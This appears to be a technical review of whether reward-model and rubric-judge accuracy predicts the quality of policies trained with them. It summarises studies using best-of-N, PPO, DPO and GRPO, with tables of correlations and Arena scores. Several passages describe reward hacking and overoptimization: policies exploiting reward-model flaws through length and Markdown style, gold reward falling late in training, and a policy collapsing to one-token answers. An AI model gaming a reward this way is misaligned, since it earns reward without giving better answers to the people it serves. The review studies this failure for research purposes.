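| How accuracy was measured | Correlation with best-of-N outcome | Correlation with PPO outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Original RewardBench pairs | 0.753 | 0.610 |
| Pairs written by Llama-3-8B, the policy's own model | 0.644 | 0.648 |
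| Pairs written by Mistral-7B | 0.680 | 0.580 |
| Pairs written by Qwen2-7B | 0.680 | 0.603 |
| Pairs written by Vicuna-7B | 0.703 | 0.527 |
| Two responses per prompt | 0.635 | 0.642 |
| Five responses per prompt, accuracy over all pairs | 0.656 | 0.671 |
| Five responses per prompt, best rank measure | 0.677 | 0.688 |

Of the five sources of test responses, the policy's own responses predicted best for PPO, but their lead over the original pairs was smaller than the spread between resampled test sets. For best-of-N, they had the lowest correlation of the five. Wen and colleagues conclude that a good test set need not come from the model being trained.

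This seems to contradict Razin and colleagues' finding that reward models caused hacking when they were accurate on public data but inaccurate on the policy's responses. The difference probably comes from the two experimental designs. Razin and colleagues' reward models were trained on different data, so one could be accurate on public responses but inaccurate on the policy's. Random label flips lower accuracy on both, so either test ranks the reward models in much the same order. A team comparing reward models with different training data is closer to Razin and colleagues' situation.

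**Quality of the compared responses.** Wen and colleagues also ranked many responses to each prompt by gold reward and built test pairs from different parts of the ranking. The most predictive pairs for best-of-N were a middling response and a poor one, while the most predictive for PPO were a top response and a middling one. Their explanation is that PPO optimizes harder, so the policy spends more of its training producing responses near the top of the ranking, where the proxy has to distinguish good responses from very good ones. If so, accuracy on a benchmark full of obviously bad rejected responses would be a weak predictor of robustness under PPO.

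Accuracy on mathematics prompts was the best predictor of the mathematics outcome under best-of-N, but not under PPO. Under best-of-N, its correlation with that outcome was 0.61, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on the other categories. Under PPO, its correlation was only 0.15, compared with 0.31 for safety accuracy. One PPO run trains a single set of weights on all the prompts, so what the policy learns from one category can change its answers in another.

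Rewording the test prompts had a similar effect. GPT-4o either paraphrased some of them or replaced them with new ones of the same type. As the share of paraphrased prompts grew, the correlation with PPO outcomes kept falling, while the correlation with best-of-N outcomes was less sensitive. The main experiment used the same prompts for testing and optimization, an advantage public leaderboards don't have.

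Five responses per prompt give ten pairs instead of one, and this raised the correlation slightly for both algorithms. Measures that use the full ranking did slightly better still. The best was ξ, a recent rank coefficient that sorts responses by gold reward and checks how much the proxy's ranking changes from one to the next. Calibration error, the gap between a reward model's implied confidence and how often it is right, predicted almost nothing, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.06. For best-of-N, none of these measures matched the 0.753 correlation from RewardBench's original pairs, so careful selection of pairs may matter more than their number.

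The benefit of using more responses per prompt depends on whether the total number of responses or the number of comparisons is held fixed. With total responses fixed, more responses per prompt generally beat more prompts, though the advantage shrank as the test set grew. But ranking five responses takes several comparisons, while ranking two takes only one. When Wen and colleagues simulated noisy annotators and fixed the number of comparisons, extra responses per prompt still helped for best-of-N, with quickly diminishing returns, but made no significant difference for PPO.

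### Similar accuracy, different curves

The normalised drop ratio describes only the final policy, so Wen and colleagues also tracked gold reward as N increased in best-of-N sampling to observe overoptimization. Gold reward hardly fell under any proxy when the gold model was trained on unflipped labels, but it fell noticeably under nearly all proxies when the gold model was trained with 15% of labels flipped. Some proxy-gold pairs from the two groups had similar accuracy.

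Gaussian noise alone would never make the gold reward fall. Wen and colleagues suggest that other kinds of error were present, both here and in the pairs that were far from the Gaussian curve. Gao and colleagues attribute the declines in their experiments mainly to responses unlike the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps.

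No function of accuracy alone can also explain what happens when the gold and proxy reward models swap roles. If model A agrees with model B on 85% of pairs, then B agrees with A on 85%, so accuracy is the same whichever model is gold. But the normalised drop ratios that Wen and colleagues plot differ depending on which model is gold, especially for PPO, where extreme values are more common.

The decline with the noisier gold model does not necessarily mean that the responses got worse. One of the nine proxies in that test, the reward model with no flipped labels, had learned from better data than the gold model, so a person might still prefer its chosen responses when they lose gold reward. The curves show that two reward models with a given level of agreement can diverge under optimization, but not which of them is closer to human judgment. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the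 Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of divergence to compare benchmark designs.

### The accuracy paradox

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) conclude in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that moderately accurate reward models produced the best policies, better than those from the most accurate reward models. They used PPO to train three sizes of T5 to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions from the QA-Feedback dataset. Separate reward models, all built on Longformer, a small language model, scored the relevance, factuality and completeness of the answers.

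Chen and colleagues varied the strength of a reward model by stopping its training at different points. They measured strength as binary classification accuracy on a test set, which ranged from 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. For each task, another reward model scored the trained policies. Across all three tasks and all three policy sizes, the highest-scoring policy was trained with a reward model of intermediate accuracy.

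Several features of the experiment weaken this result. The graders were only 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9% accurate, hardly better than the strongest reward models they helped assess. Chen and colleagues list one random seed and plot the results as surfaces without error bars. They also pick out the best-performing policy from many, which favours reward models in the middle of the accuracy range. If ten reward models produced equally good policies, chance alone would put a model other than the most accurate one first nine times in ten.

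Chen and colleagues suggest that very accurate reward models lead to overfitting, while moderately accurate ones give feedback better suited to the task. Their measurements don't show a consistent mechanism. Compared with the most accurate reward model, the one that trained the best policy gave higher and more variable rewards for relevance, higher and less variable rewards for factuality, and lower but more variable rewards for completeness. Razin and colleagues' theory that reward variance speeds up learning could explain the relevance and completeness results, but the factuality result is the opposite of what it predicts. The theory also concerns variance across responses to the same prompt, which is not quite what Chen and colleagues plot.

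The experiment provides little evidence about reward hacking, because PPO ran with a fairly strong KL penalty of 0.3 and stopped if the divergence passed a threshold, to keep policies from gaming the reward. It supports only the modest claim that, among small models on one dataset, a few extra points of reward model accuracy did not reliably improve the best policy reached. Chen and colleagues call for tests on other datasets, larger policies and other reward model designs.

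### Why real reward models may be harder to predict

Wen and colleagues' experiment is the stronger of the two, but random label flips are a mild form of error. Suppose raters prefer response A to response B with probability q, and a fraction p of labels is then flipped at random. The share of labels that favour A becomes:

p + (1 − 2p)q

Randomly flipping fewer than half of the labels doesn't change which response in a pair is preferred more often. With 30% of labels flipped, a 90% preference for response A becomes a 66% preference. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A's lead shrinks from 2.2 points to about 0.7. With unlimited data, then, flips would compress the scores but leave every ranking intact. With limited data they add noise, but the noise doesn't systematically favor traits such as length or confidence.

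Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped labels in four public preference datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of labels flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy. Their predicted probabilities moved closer to 50%, which indicates lower confidence rather than reversed preferences.

This compression may also have made accuracy seem more predictive than it was in Wen and colleagues' PPO runs. More flips lower accuracy and probably bring scores closer together, which can also slow learning. If accuracy and the spread of scores fell together across the ten reward models, the apparent effect of accuracy would include the effect of the narrower spread. Accuracy and spread can vary separately among reward models from different developers.

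Wen and colleagues tested other sources of error, using only best-of-N. They trained one set of reward models on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and gave the reward models in another set different amounts of training data. The correlation was much lower in the second set, possibly because those reward models were so similar in accuracy. Teams choosing among the top entries on a leaderboard usually face similarly small differences. Wen and colleagues also compared public reward models' RewardBench scores with the results of best-of-32 on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions graded here by GPT-4o. Higher scores tended to go with better results, but reward models with similar scores still gave noticeably different results.

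In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of varied reward models under reinforcement learning. They took 13 reward models with a wide range of RewardBench 2 scores and used each to train four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters, with three runs per combination. ArmoRM, which was not among the 13, provided the gold reward. The Spearman correlation between accuracy and the gain in gold reward stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. They saw similar trends with a different gold model and with a GPT judge comparing the responses, so the result doesn't depend on ArmoRM.

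According to Shang and colleagues, one reason counting errors works badly is that some errors help. In one of their simulations, the best response earns a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1, and the mediocre response starts out more likely than the best one. A policy trained on these correct rewards puts nearly all its probability on the mediocre response and then stalls there. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the policy moves straight to the best one. They prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large when the best response is rare enough at the start. This error lowers accuracy in the same way as one that sends the policy towards a bad response.

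The fall from about 0.6 in Wen and colleagues' PPO runs to below 0.4 can't be attributed entirely to the kind of error, because Shang and colleagues also used different policies, a different algorithm (RLOO) and prompts from UltraFeedback, and they measured the raw gain in gold reward instead of the normalised drop ratio. But their reward models are much closer to the ones a team would choose between.

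## Benchmark scores compared with policies trained on scalar reward models

A gold reward model makes hundreds of comparisons practical, but it doesn't measure whether people like the trained policy or whether the policy solves more problems. Some benchmark developers have measured those outcomes directly. They optimize a policy with each of several reward models and check whether the reward models that score highest on the benchmark produce the best results. Each result can require a full training run, so most of these studies have few data points, and some use a procedure that needs less compute than reinforcement learning.

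### Human votes on nine trained policies

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, validated PPE against votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare responses from two anonymous models. They chose nine popular reward models with high RewardBench scores and used each to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO (direct preference optimization). DPO trains a policy on fixed pairs of responses. For each pair it minimizes

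−log σ(β × [log(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected))])

where π is the policy in training, π₀ is the starting policy, σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. The loss falls as the chosen response gains probability relative to the rejected one. The reward model affects training only by deciding which responses go into the pairs.

The starting policy generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, a reward model's top-scoring response became the chosen one, and a response at a random rank became the rejected one. Frick and colleagues used the same random ranks for all nine reward models, so the nine training sets differed only in how the reward models had ordered the responses. They put the trained policies on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024 and collected 12,190 votes.

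| Reward model | Accuracy on human votes, hard prompts | Accuracy on checkable problems | Arena score of trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 60% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 61% | 1189 |
| None (starting policy) | – | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 61% | 1176 |
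| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 61% | 1172 |

Each Arena score has a 95% confidence interval of about ±10 points. Only the top four policies clearly beat the starting policy, and four of the nine were no better. The best policy scored 44 points higher than the worst, which on the Arena's scale means users would prefer the best one about 56% of the time.

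PPE has 12 metrics, seven computed on human votes and five on checkable problems. Plain accuracy on the human votes correlated best with the Arena scores. PPE also tests whether a reward model's scores, averaged over many responses, put 20 well-known language models in the same order as human voters did. Performance on this test had almost no correlation with the Arena scores. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ordered the 20 models best of the nine reward models, but it was the least accurate on individual pairs, and its policy was among the worst. Averaging over thousands of responses removes errors that remain in the individual pairs used for DPO.

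On the checkable problems, accuracy and AUC (the probability that a correct response outscores an incorrect one) were the best predictors. Mathematics was the most predictive single subject. Frick and colleagues report an overall correlation of 0.77 between their evaluations and the votes. Accuracy's correlation with the votes rose to 0.80 when they judged each reward model by its weaker prompt categories instead of its average. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one domain during training.

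RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the same votes. But all nine reward models scored near the top of RewardBench, so this shows only that the benchmark could not separate the top models; it might still have separated good reward models from poor ones.

A correlation of 0.77 from nine reward models is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues compared dozens of combinations of metric and domain, and the highest correlation among so many will usually overstate the true one. Much of the relationship also depends on the two Athene reward models, which some of them had helped to build. Voters did not know which model they were judging, so this overlap is no reason to doubt the Arena scores. But in the table above, the correlation between accuracy on human votes and Arena score is about 0.71 for all nine reward models and 0.28 without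 the Athene pair, so accuracy is a weak predictor of how the other seven rank.

The policies' gains came partly from style. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the Arena scores for length and Markdown formatting, the best policy's lead over the starting policy shrank from 38 points to 32. The scores' correlation with accuracy on human votes fell slightly, while their correlation with accuracy on checkable problems stayed the same.

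### Selecting from a handful of responses

Other benchmark developers validate their scores with best-of-N instead of a training run. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) had scalar reward models pick one of five responses to each prompt from three outside benchmarks: MixEval-Hard and Arena-Hard, which test general ability, and AdvBench, which tests safety. In some trials the five responses came from one language model, and in others from five different ones. The paper ranked the reward models by the quality of their picks and computed the Spearman correlation with their ranking on the RMB benchmark.

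RMB's scores correlated positively with best-of-5 results, while RewardBench did poorly on the same test. Zhou and colleagues found that RMB's lists, which contain one preferred response and several rejected ones, generally predicted those results better than its pairs did. They suggest that lists may be the better way to evaluate reward models.

This advantage may not carry over to training. Picking a winner from a list is almost the same task as best-of-5, the outcome the lists are meant to predict. The lists are also harder and spread the reward models' scores more widely, which makes differences easier to detect. Best-of-5 is very mild optimization, with a KL divergence of 0.8 nats from the original policy. Zhou and colleagues say they avoided PPO because it is slow and unstable.

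They also found that the rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of −0.57 among the top ten reward models, so a single average can hide a trade-off between the two.

Malik and colleagues ran a much larger best-of-N test for RewardBench 2. Its 1,865 prompts fall into six domains:

- Factuality (475 prompts) tests whether a reward model notices false statements, many of them subtle.
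- Precise instruction following (160) adds a constraint to each prompt, such as answering without the letter "u", and a program checks whether the response obeys it.
- Math (183) ranges from middle-school problems to college level.
- Safety (450) tests whether a reward model favours refusal when a request calls for it.
- Focus (495) pairs a good answer with answers to slightly different questions.
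- Ties (102) has questions with many equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow".

The Ties score tests whether every correct answer outscores every incorrect one, and whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. Suppose a reward model gives the correct answers "red" and "green" 3.0 and 2.6, and the incorrect answer "brown" 1.0. It passes both tests, because the correct answers differ by 0.4 and the lower of them beats "brown" by 1.6. If "green" scored 1.5, the model would pass only the first test. A policy trained on those scores would gain more reward by switching from "green" to "red" than from "brown" to "green", so it might lose variety without becoming more accurate. The overall benchmark score is the unweighted average of the six domains, so the 102 Ties prompts count as much as the 495 Focus prompts.

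For the best-of-N test, Tulu 3 8B SFT, an instruction-tuned model from Ai2, wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge, reasoning, chat and instruction following. Malik and colleagues had each of 113 reward models pick one response per prompt. The average quality of a reward model's picks correlated at 0.87 with its RewardBench 2 score. Factuality was the benchmark's most predictive domain. Focus and Ties were less predictive, perhaps because none of the seven tests measures those skills directly.

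The 0.87 correlation comes from a wide range of reward models and a fairly weak policy. Malik and colleagues also tried stronger policies, but so many of the 16 responses were correct that the choice of reward model made little difference. The correlation is likely to be weaker for a team that has a strong policy and is choosing among good reward models.

### The plateau under PPO

*RM-Bench* (2024) compares the scores of four reward models, each trained on a different preference dataset of 60,000 examples, with the results of the policies that PPO trained on them. Across mathematics, coding and safety tasks, RM-Bench scores correlated with the policies' results at 0.55 (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 for RewardBench (p = 0.51). These p-values correspond to 12 data points, one per reward model in each of the three areas. The points aren't independent because each policy supplies three of them,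 so the evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest.

Malik and colleagues carried out 17 PPO runs, each with a different reward model they had trained themselves. All runs started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, used prompts from the Tulu preference data and had a KL penalty with a weight of 0.05. The outcome was the average score on nine tasks, on which the starting policy scored 54.1. The reward models fall into four groups:

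| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 result | PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu models, with Tulu data in their training | 49.8 to 68.5 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Three built on Tulu, trained on flipped labels | 6.1, 22.1, 41.4 | 20.8, 39.7, 49.8 | 38.0, 54.2, 56.4 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Two built on Tulu, trained only on Skywork data | 65.8, 67.1 | 49.2, 50.0 | 58.5, 57.0 |

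The best-of-16 and PPO columns use different sets of tasks, so their values aren't comparable with each other.

The nine reward models in the first row have the same base model and training data as the policy. Their benchmark scores differ by almost 19 points, yet all nine policies scored within 1.2 points of one another. The best PPO result, 60.7, came from a reward model with a benchmark score of 55.5, the second lowest of the nine. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score, 49.8, produced a policy that scored 60.2, slightly above the 59.8 from the reward model with the highest. Malik and colleagues conclude that PPO results level off once a reward model is reasonably good.

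The nine results are so close that random variation between runs could easily change their order. The correlation between benchmark score and PPO result across the nine is about −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few runs, so these results don't show that a less accurate reward model is better.

The plateau may also be a limit of the training set-up rather than the reward models. Ai2's DPO model, trained directly on the same Tulu preference data, scored 60.3 on the same tasks. If about 60 is the most this policy can achieve with these prompts and preferences, a more accurate reward model can't raise the score further. A policy with more room to improve, or a harder set of tasks, might reveal differences among the nine reward models.

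The benchmark did identify very bad reward models. One that scored 6.1, far below the 25% expected from guessing on most items, lowered the policy's result by 16 points. One that scored 22.1 produced no gain, and one that scored 41.4 produced a gain of about two points. These three models strongly affect the overall correlation between RewardBench 2 score and PPO result. It is about 0.72 across all 17 runs, but removing the single worst reward model lowers it to about 0.21. The damage was deliberate, as in the label-flip experiments of Wen and colleagues, and few teams would consider a reward model trained on reversed preferences.

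Correlations are also low in other studies that compare reward models of similar quality. *R-Align* (2026) compares reward models that write out their reasoning, all with accuracies between about 73% and 76% on one benchmark, and finds a correlation of 0.37 between accuracy and the results of the policies trained with them. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow an individual user's preferences, reports Spearman correlations of 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with PPO results. Its values on NDCG, a measure that gives more weight to the top of the ranking, were above 0.9, so the benchmark may be more useful for finding the best few reward models than for ordering the rest.

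### Reward models that don't match the policy

The other five reward models in Malik and colleagues' PPO experiment had benchmark scores between 65.8 and 72.6, and three of them scored higher than all nine matched models. None of the policies trained with these five reached a score of 59.

Two runs isolate the effect of the base model. Malik and colleagues trained one reward model from Tulu 3 8B SFT and another from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using the same preference data, learning rate and number of epochs. The Llama version scored higher on RewardBench 2 (72.6 versus 68.0). But PPO with the Llama version raised the policy's score by only 0.4 points, to 54.5, while PPO with the Tulu version raised it to 60.4. The gap remained when they reduced the KL penalty weight to 0.0325.

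The mismatch is small because Tulu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both come from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and differ only in their later training. Malik and colleagues used only reward models with the same tokenizer as the policy, so the experiment doesn't cover reward models from unrelated families.

The three Llama-based reward models had the best best-of-16 results of all 17 when choosing among responses from the same Tulu model that PPO started with, so poor judgment of the starting policy's responses can't explain the loss. The problem must lie in how PPO uses their scores or in how they score the new responses that appear as the policy changes. Malik and colleagues do not identify the cause. In a separate test with 977 prompts and responses from eight language models, they found that reward models tend to favour text from their own base model or its close relatives. A Llama-based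 reward model might therefore push a Tulu policy towards Llama's style without improving its answers, but no one has tested this explanation on these runs. Differences in reward variance, which Razin and colleagues studied, might also explain the loss.

The two reward models trained only on Skywork data seem to have a different problem, because they share the policy's base model but still did worse than all but one of the nine matched reward models in both best-of-16 and PPO. Malik and colleagues attribute the weaker PPO results to a mismatch between the reward models' training prompts and the PPO prompts. The training responses differ too, because the Tulu preference data includes responses written by Tulu 3 8B SFT itself. The Skywork data may contain no text from that policy, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the prompts from that of the responses.

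Other accuracy benchmarks would have misled a team in the same way. Malik and colleagues scored the 17 reward models on RewardBench, RM-Bench and PPE, and the scores from every pair of benchmarks had a correlation of at least 0.89. The three Llama-based reward models had the highest scores on RewardBench and on PPE's checkable problems, and three of the four highest on RM-Bench were mismatched or nearly tied with them. The reward model that produced the best PPO policy had the lowest score of the nine matched ones on both RewardBench and RM-Bench.

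The DPO results from Frick and colleagues show no such advantage for a matching base model. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B has the same base as the policy they trained but did not improve it, while InternLM2-7B-Reward, from an unrelated family, clearly did. A mismatch may do less harm when the reward model scores only the starting policy's responses, although the nine reward models also differed in many other ways.

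Malik and colleagues conclude that high benchmark accuracy is necessary for good reinforcement learning but not sufficient. They recommend using the benchmark to choose a reward model for best-of-N. For PPO, they advise teams to train their own base model with the data and method behind a high-scoring reward model, instead of downloading the finished checkpoint. The paired runs above support this advice, since the same data and method worked far better on the policy's own base model. High accuracy was necessary only in a loose sense, because a score of about 50 was high enough in these runs.

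### What the best checkpoint leaves out

These studies measure how much a reward model can improve a policy. They provide much less evidence about reward hacking, because their methods prevent it or remove it from the results.

In Frick and colleagues' experiment, the reward model scored 16 responses per prompt from the starting policy and was not used again. The policy could learn flaws from the chosen responses, such as unnecessary length. But the reward model never scored new responses during training, so training could not reinforce the ones it would have overrated. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that PPO may cause more overoptimization and may need reward models with different qualities.

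PPO does allow that kind of search, but Malik and colleagues report only the best intermediate checkpoint for each reward model, chosen from runs with several hyperparameter settings. Suppose one policy rises from 54 to 60 and stays there, while another reaches 60 early and then falls to 50 as it learns to exploit the reward model. Both would be reported as 60. The plateau among the nine matched reward models could therefore hide large differences in how long their policies stayed good. The KL penalty makes a late collapse less likely, but readers can't tell from the published averages whether one occurred.

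Other benchmark developers also keep only the best checkpoint. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025), which introduces the benchmark MRMBench, describes saving a checkpoint every 200 PPO steps and keeping the one with the best reward score on validation data, to deal with overoptimization. Results from checkpoints chosen this way don't show which reward model would degrade the policy least if training ran too long.

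That difference can be large even between reward models that score similarly in milder tests. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compares several reward models built on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using a larger reward model, UltraRM-13b, to provide the gold reward. Three of them performed about equally in best-of-N, but when each was used to train a 1-billion-parameter policy with PPO, the gold reward soon fell for two of the three, which the paper attributes to reward hacking.

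PPE also measures how much a reward model's accuracy declines as it chooses among more responses. On problems with checkable answers, Frick and colleagues recorded how often the reward model picked a correct response as the number of responses grew from 1 to 32, and reported both the highest value and the final one. With responses from Claude 3 Haiku, InternLM2-7B-Reward peaked at 56.5% on average across five subjects but ended at 46.2%. With responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it fell only from 60.8% to 58.1%. The same reward model can be much easier to overoptimize with one policy's responses than with another's. These measures added little to predictions of the Arena scores, but Frick and colleagues suggest they may be more useful for algorithms with a higher risk of overoptimization.

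*RM-Bench* comes closest to testing for a specific exploit. Its hard score measures accuracy on cases where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. Among the four PPO policies, those trained with reward models that had higher hard scores on chat prompts relied less on length and Markdown for their Arena-Hard results. This links a benchmark score to a known way of gaining reward without giving better answers, but the evidence is weak because there are only four policies.

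## Judge agreement and the quality of the trained policy

In fields such as medicine and law, where no program can check an answer, many teams now train policies against judges that grade each response with a rubric. They usually compare these judges by how often their verdicts match those of a stronger judge. Two studies from September 2026 tested whether higher agreement leads to a better final policy. In both, it often did not, although in one, very low agreement did indicate a very bad judge.

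### From rubric to reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained policies with GRPO on rubric scores for medical and scientific questions. In the version of the formula that both 2026 studies use, the reward is:

reward = (total weight of the criteria marked as met) / (total of the positive weights)

Criteria with negative weights describe faults, so a response loses points for meeting them.

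One of the medical questions in Gunjal et al. is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 mEq, but the reference answer is to start with about 150 mEq. The rubric gives 5 points for applying the formula, 5 for the safe dose, 4 for explaining why the first dose should be partial, 3 for showing the calculation, 3 for using the patient's data and 2 for interpreting the base deficit. An answer loses 1 point if it recommends the full amount without mentioning the risk of overcorrection.

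Suppose a response uses the patient's data, shows the calculation correctly and recommends all 780 mEq with no warning. It earns 5 + 3 + 3 − 1 = 10 points out of 22, a reward of 0.45. The reward rises to 0.68 if the judge wrongly accepts the safe-dose criterion, but only to 0.55 if the judge wrongly accepts the base-deficit criterion instead. An agreement score counts the two mistakes equally, each as one wrong verdict.

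### Twelve judges and the policies they trained

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, screened 52 language models as rubric judges. The other models' agreement with Claude Opus 4.6 on responses from Qwen3-8B ranged from 51% to 92%, excluding one model that almost never returned a verdict. They used 12 of the 52 to train Qwen3 policies with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with physician-written rubrics. They also trained the 8B policy on financial and legal tasks from PRBench, another rubric dataset. All runs used GRPO with eight responses per prompt and no KL penalty.

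Three frontier models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) provided the reference verdicts and also graded the trained policies on separate tasks. Plesner and colleagues summarize agreement with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the fraction of the judge's "met" verdicts that the reference judge agrees with, and recall is the fraction of the reference judge's "met" verdicts that the judge also gives.

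The HealthBench results below cover a set of hard tasks and a mixed set that adds easier ones. A dash means no completed run is available.

| Training judge | F1, hard | 8B policy, hard | F1, mixed | 8B policy, mixed | 1.7B policy, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
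| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.46 | – |
| Ministral 14B | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
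| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.03 |
| None (untrained policy) | – | 0.16 | – | 0.33 | 0.29 |

LFM2 24B's low agreement with the reference judges showed that it was a bad judge. The reference judges marked about 40% of criteria as met, so a judge that marked every criterion as met would have an F1 of about 0.57, slightly above LFM2's. The 8B policy still improved a little with LFM2 as its judge, but the 1.7B policy collapsed to responses about one token long.

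Among the better judges, F1 was less useful for predicting the trained policy's score. The two Gemma judges had F1 scores of 0.83 and 0.76, but both produced an 8B policy that scored 0.34 on the hard tasks. On the mixed tasks, GPT-OSS-20B had an F1 of 0.81 and produced a policy that scored 0.37, while Grok 4.20 had a lower F1 of 0.71 but produced a policy that scored 0.46.

The worst 8B policy was trained with Qwen3-8B, a judge with a respectable F1. The policy's score on the hard tasks fell to 0.08, half its untrained level. This policy had started as a copy of the judge, but the 4B and 1.7B policies also fell below their untrained scores with the same judge, so self-grading can't be the whole explanation. During screening, Qwen3-8B failed to return a verdict on 8.2% of criteria, the highest rate among the 12 judges. Failed calls may have distorted the rewards, but Plesner and colleagues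 leave the cause of the declines unresolved.

How well agreement appears to predict policy quality depends largely on one judge, Qwen3-8B. Across all 12 judges, the correlation between F1 and the 8B policy's score is about 0.27 on the hard tasks and 0.15 on the mixed ones. Excluding Qwen3-8B raises the correlations to 0.82 and 0.58, and excluding LFM2 as well lowers them to 0.65 and 0.28. Agreement is moderately informative about most judges, but it did not identify the most damaging one.

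Plesner and colleagues' own regressions show the same pattern. When they excluded the Qwen3-8B judge, the judge's identity explained an additional 26% of the variation in policy scores, and plain accuracy accounted for about two-thirds of that. When they included it and looked only at 8B policies, the judge's identity explained an additional 43%, but F1 explained only 3%.

The differences between judges are probably real, since the same judges tend to do well at every policy size. On the mixed tasks, only the two Gemma judges and Gemini 3 Flash raised the 1.7B policy above its untrained score. Seven of the 11 completed runs ended below that score, including the run with GPT-OSS-20B, the judge with the second-highest F1.

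On the financial tasks, policies trained with six of the eight judges scored 0.45 or 0.46, although those judges' F1 scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.80. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B, which had an F1 of 0.76, scored 0.38. In that run, the share of responses cut off at the 5,000-token limit rose from 9% to 96%, so the low score may reflect truncated answers.

Agreement with the reference verdicts helped little in selecting a judge. Plesner and colleagues applied various selection rules to the 8B results and calculated how much of the best available improvement each rule would have captured. Choosing the judge whose verdicts correlated best with the reference verdicts captured 85%, while choosing the cheapest judge, regardless of agreement, captured 82%. Always using Gemma 4 26B captured 95%, but they picked that judge after seeing the results.

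Other studies also find that a stronger judge does not always train a better policy. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, policies trained with Qwen judges of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters scored 26.7%, 25.0% and 26.2%, respectively. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, cites a checklist judge that is less accurate than specialized reward models on RewardBench but trains better policies.

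### Uncertainty in both sets of scores

The F1 scores come from small samples of 20 tasks for the hard set and 40 for the mixed one. The 40 HealthBench tasks contain 454 criteria, so an accuracy of 80% would have a standard error of about 2 points, or more if errors cluster within responses. Grok and Mistral Small 4 each have the same agreement figures on both sets, while every other judge's figures change. Grok's F1 on the mixed tasks may therefore come from only one of the two samples, and the contrast with GPT-OSS-20B depends on that score.

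The three reference judges all gave the same verdict on only 81.5% of criteria, and agreement between pairs ranged from 84% to 91%. Two human experts checked 50 of Opus's verdicts and found no errors, but 50 verdicts are too few to rule out an error rate of several percent.

The policy scores are uncertain too. API failures and grading costs stopped some runs early, so Grok has no results for the smaller policies. Plesner and colleagues did not repeat runs with different random seeds in a controlled way. The gap between 0.37 and 0.46 is unlikely to be chance alone, but many judges in the table are only 0.01 or 0.02 apart. The baselines also look noisy, since the untrained 4B policy scored 0.38 on the mixed tasks and the untrained 8B policy only 0.33.

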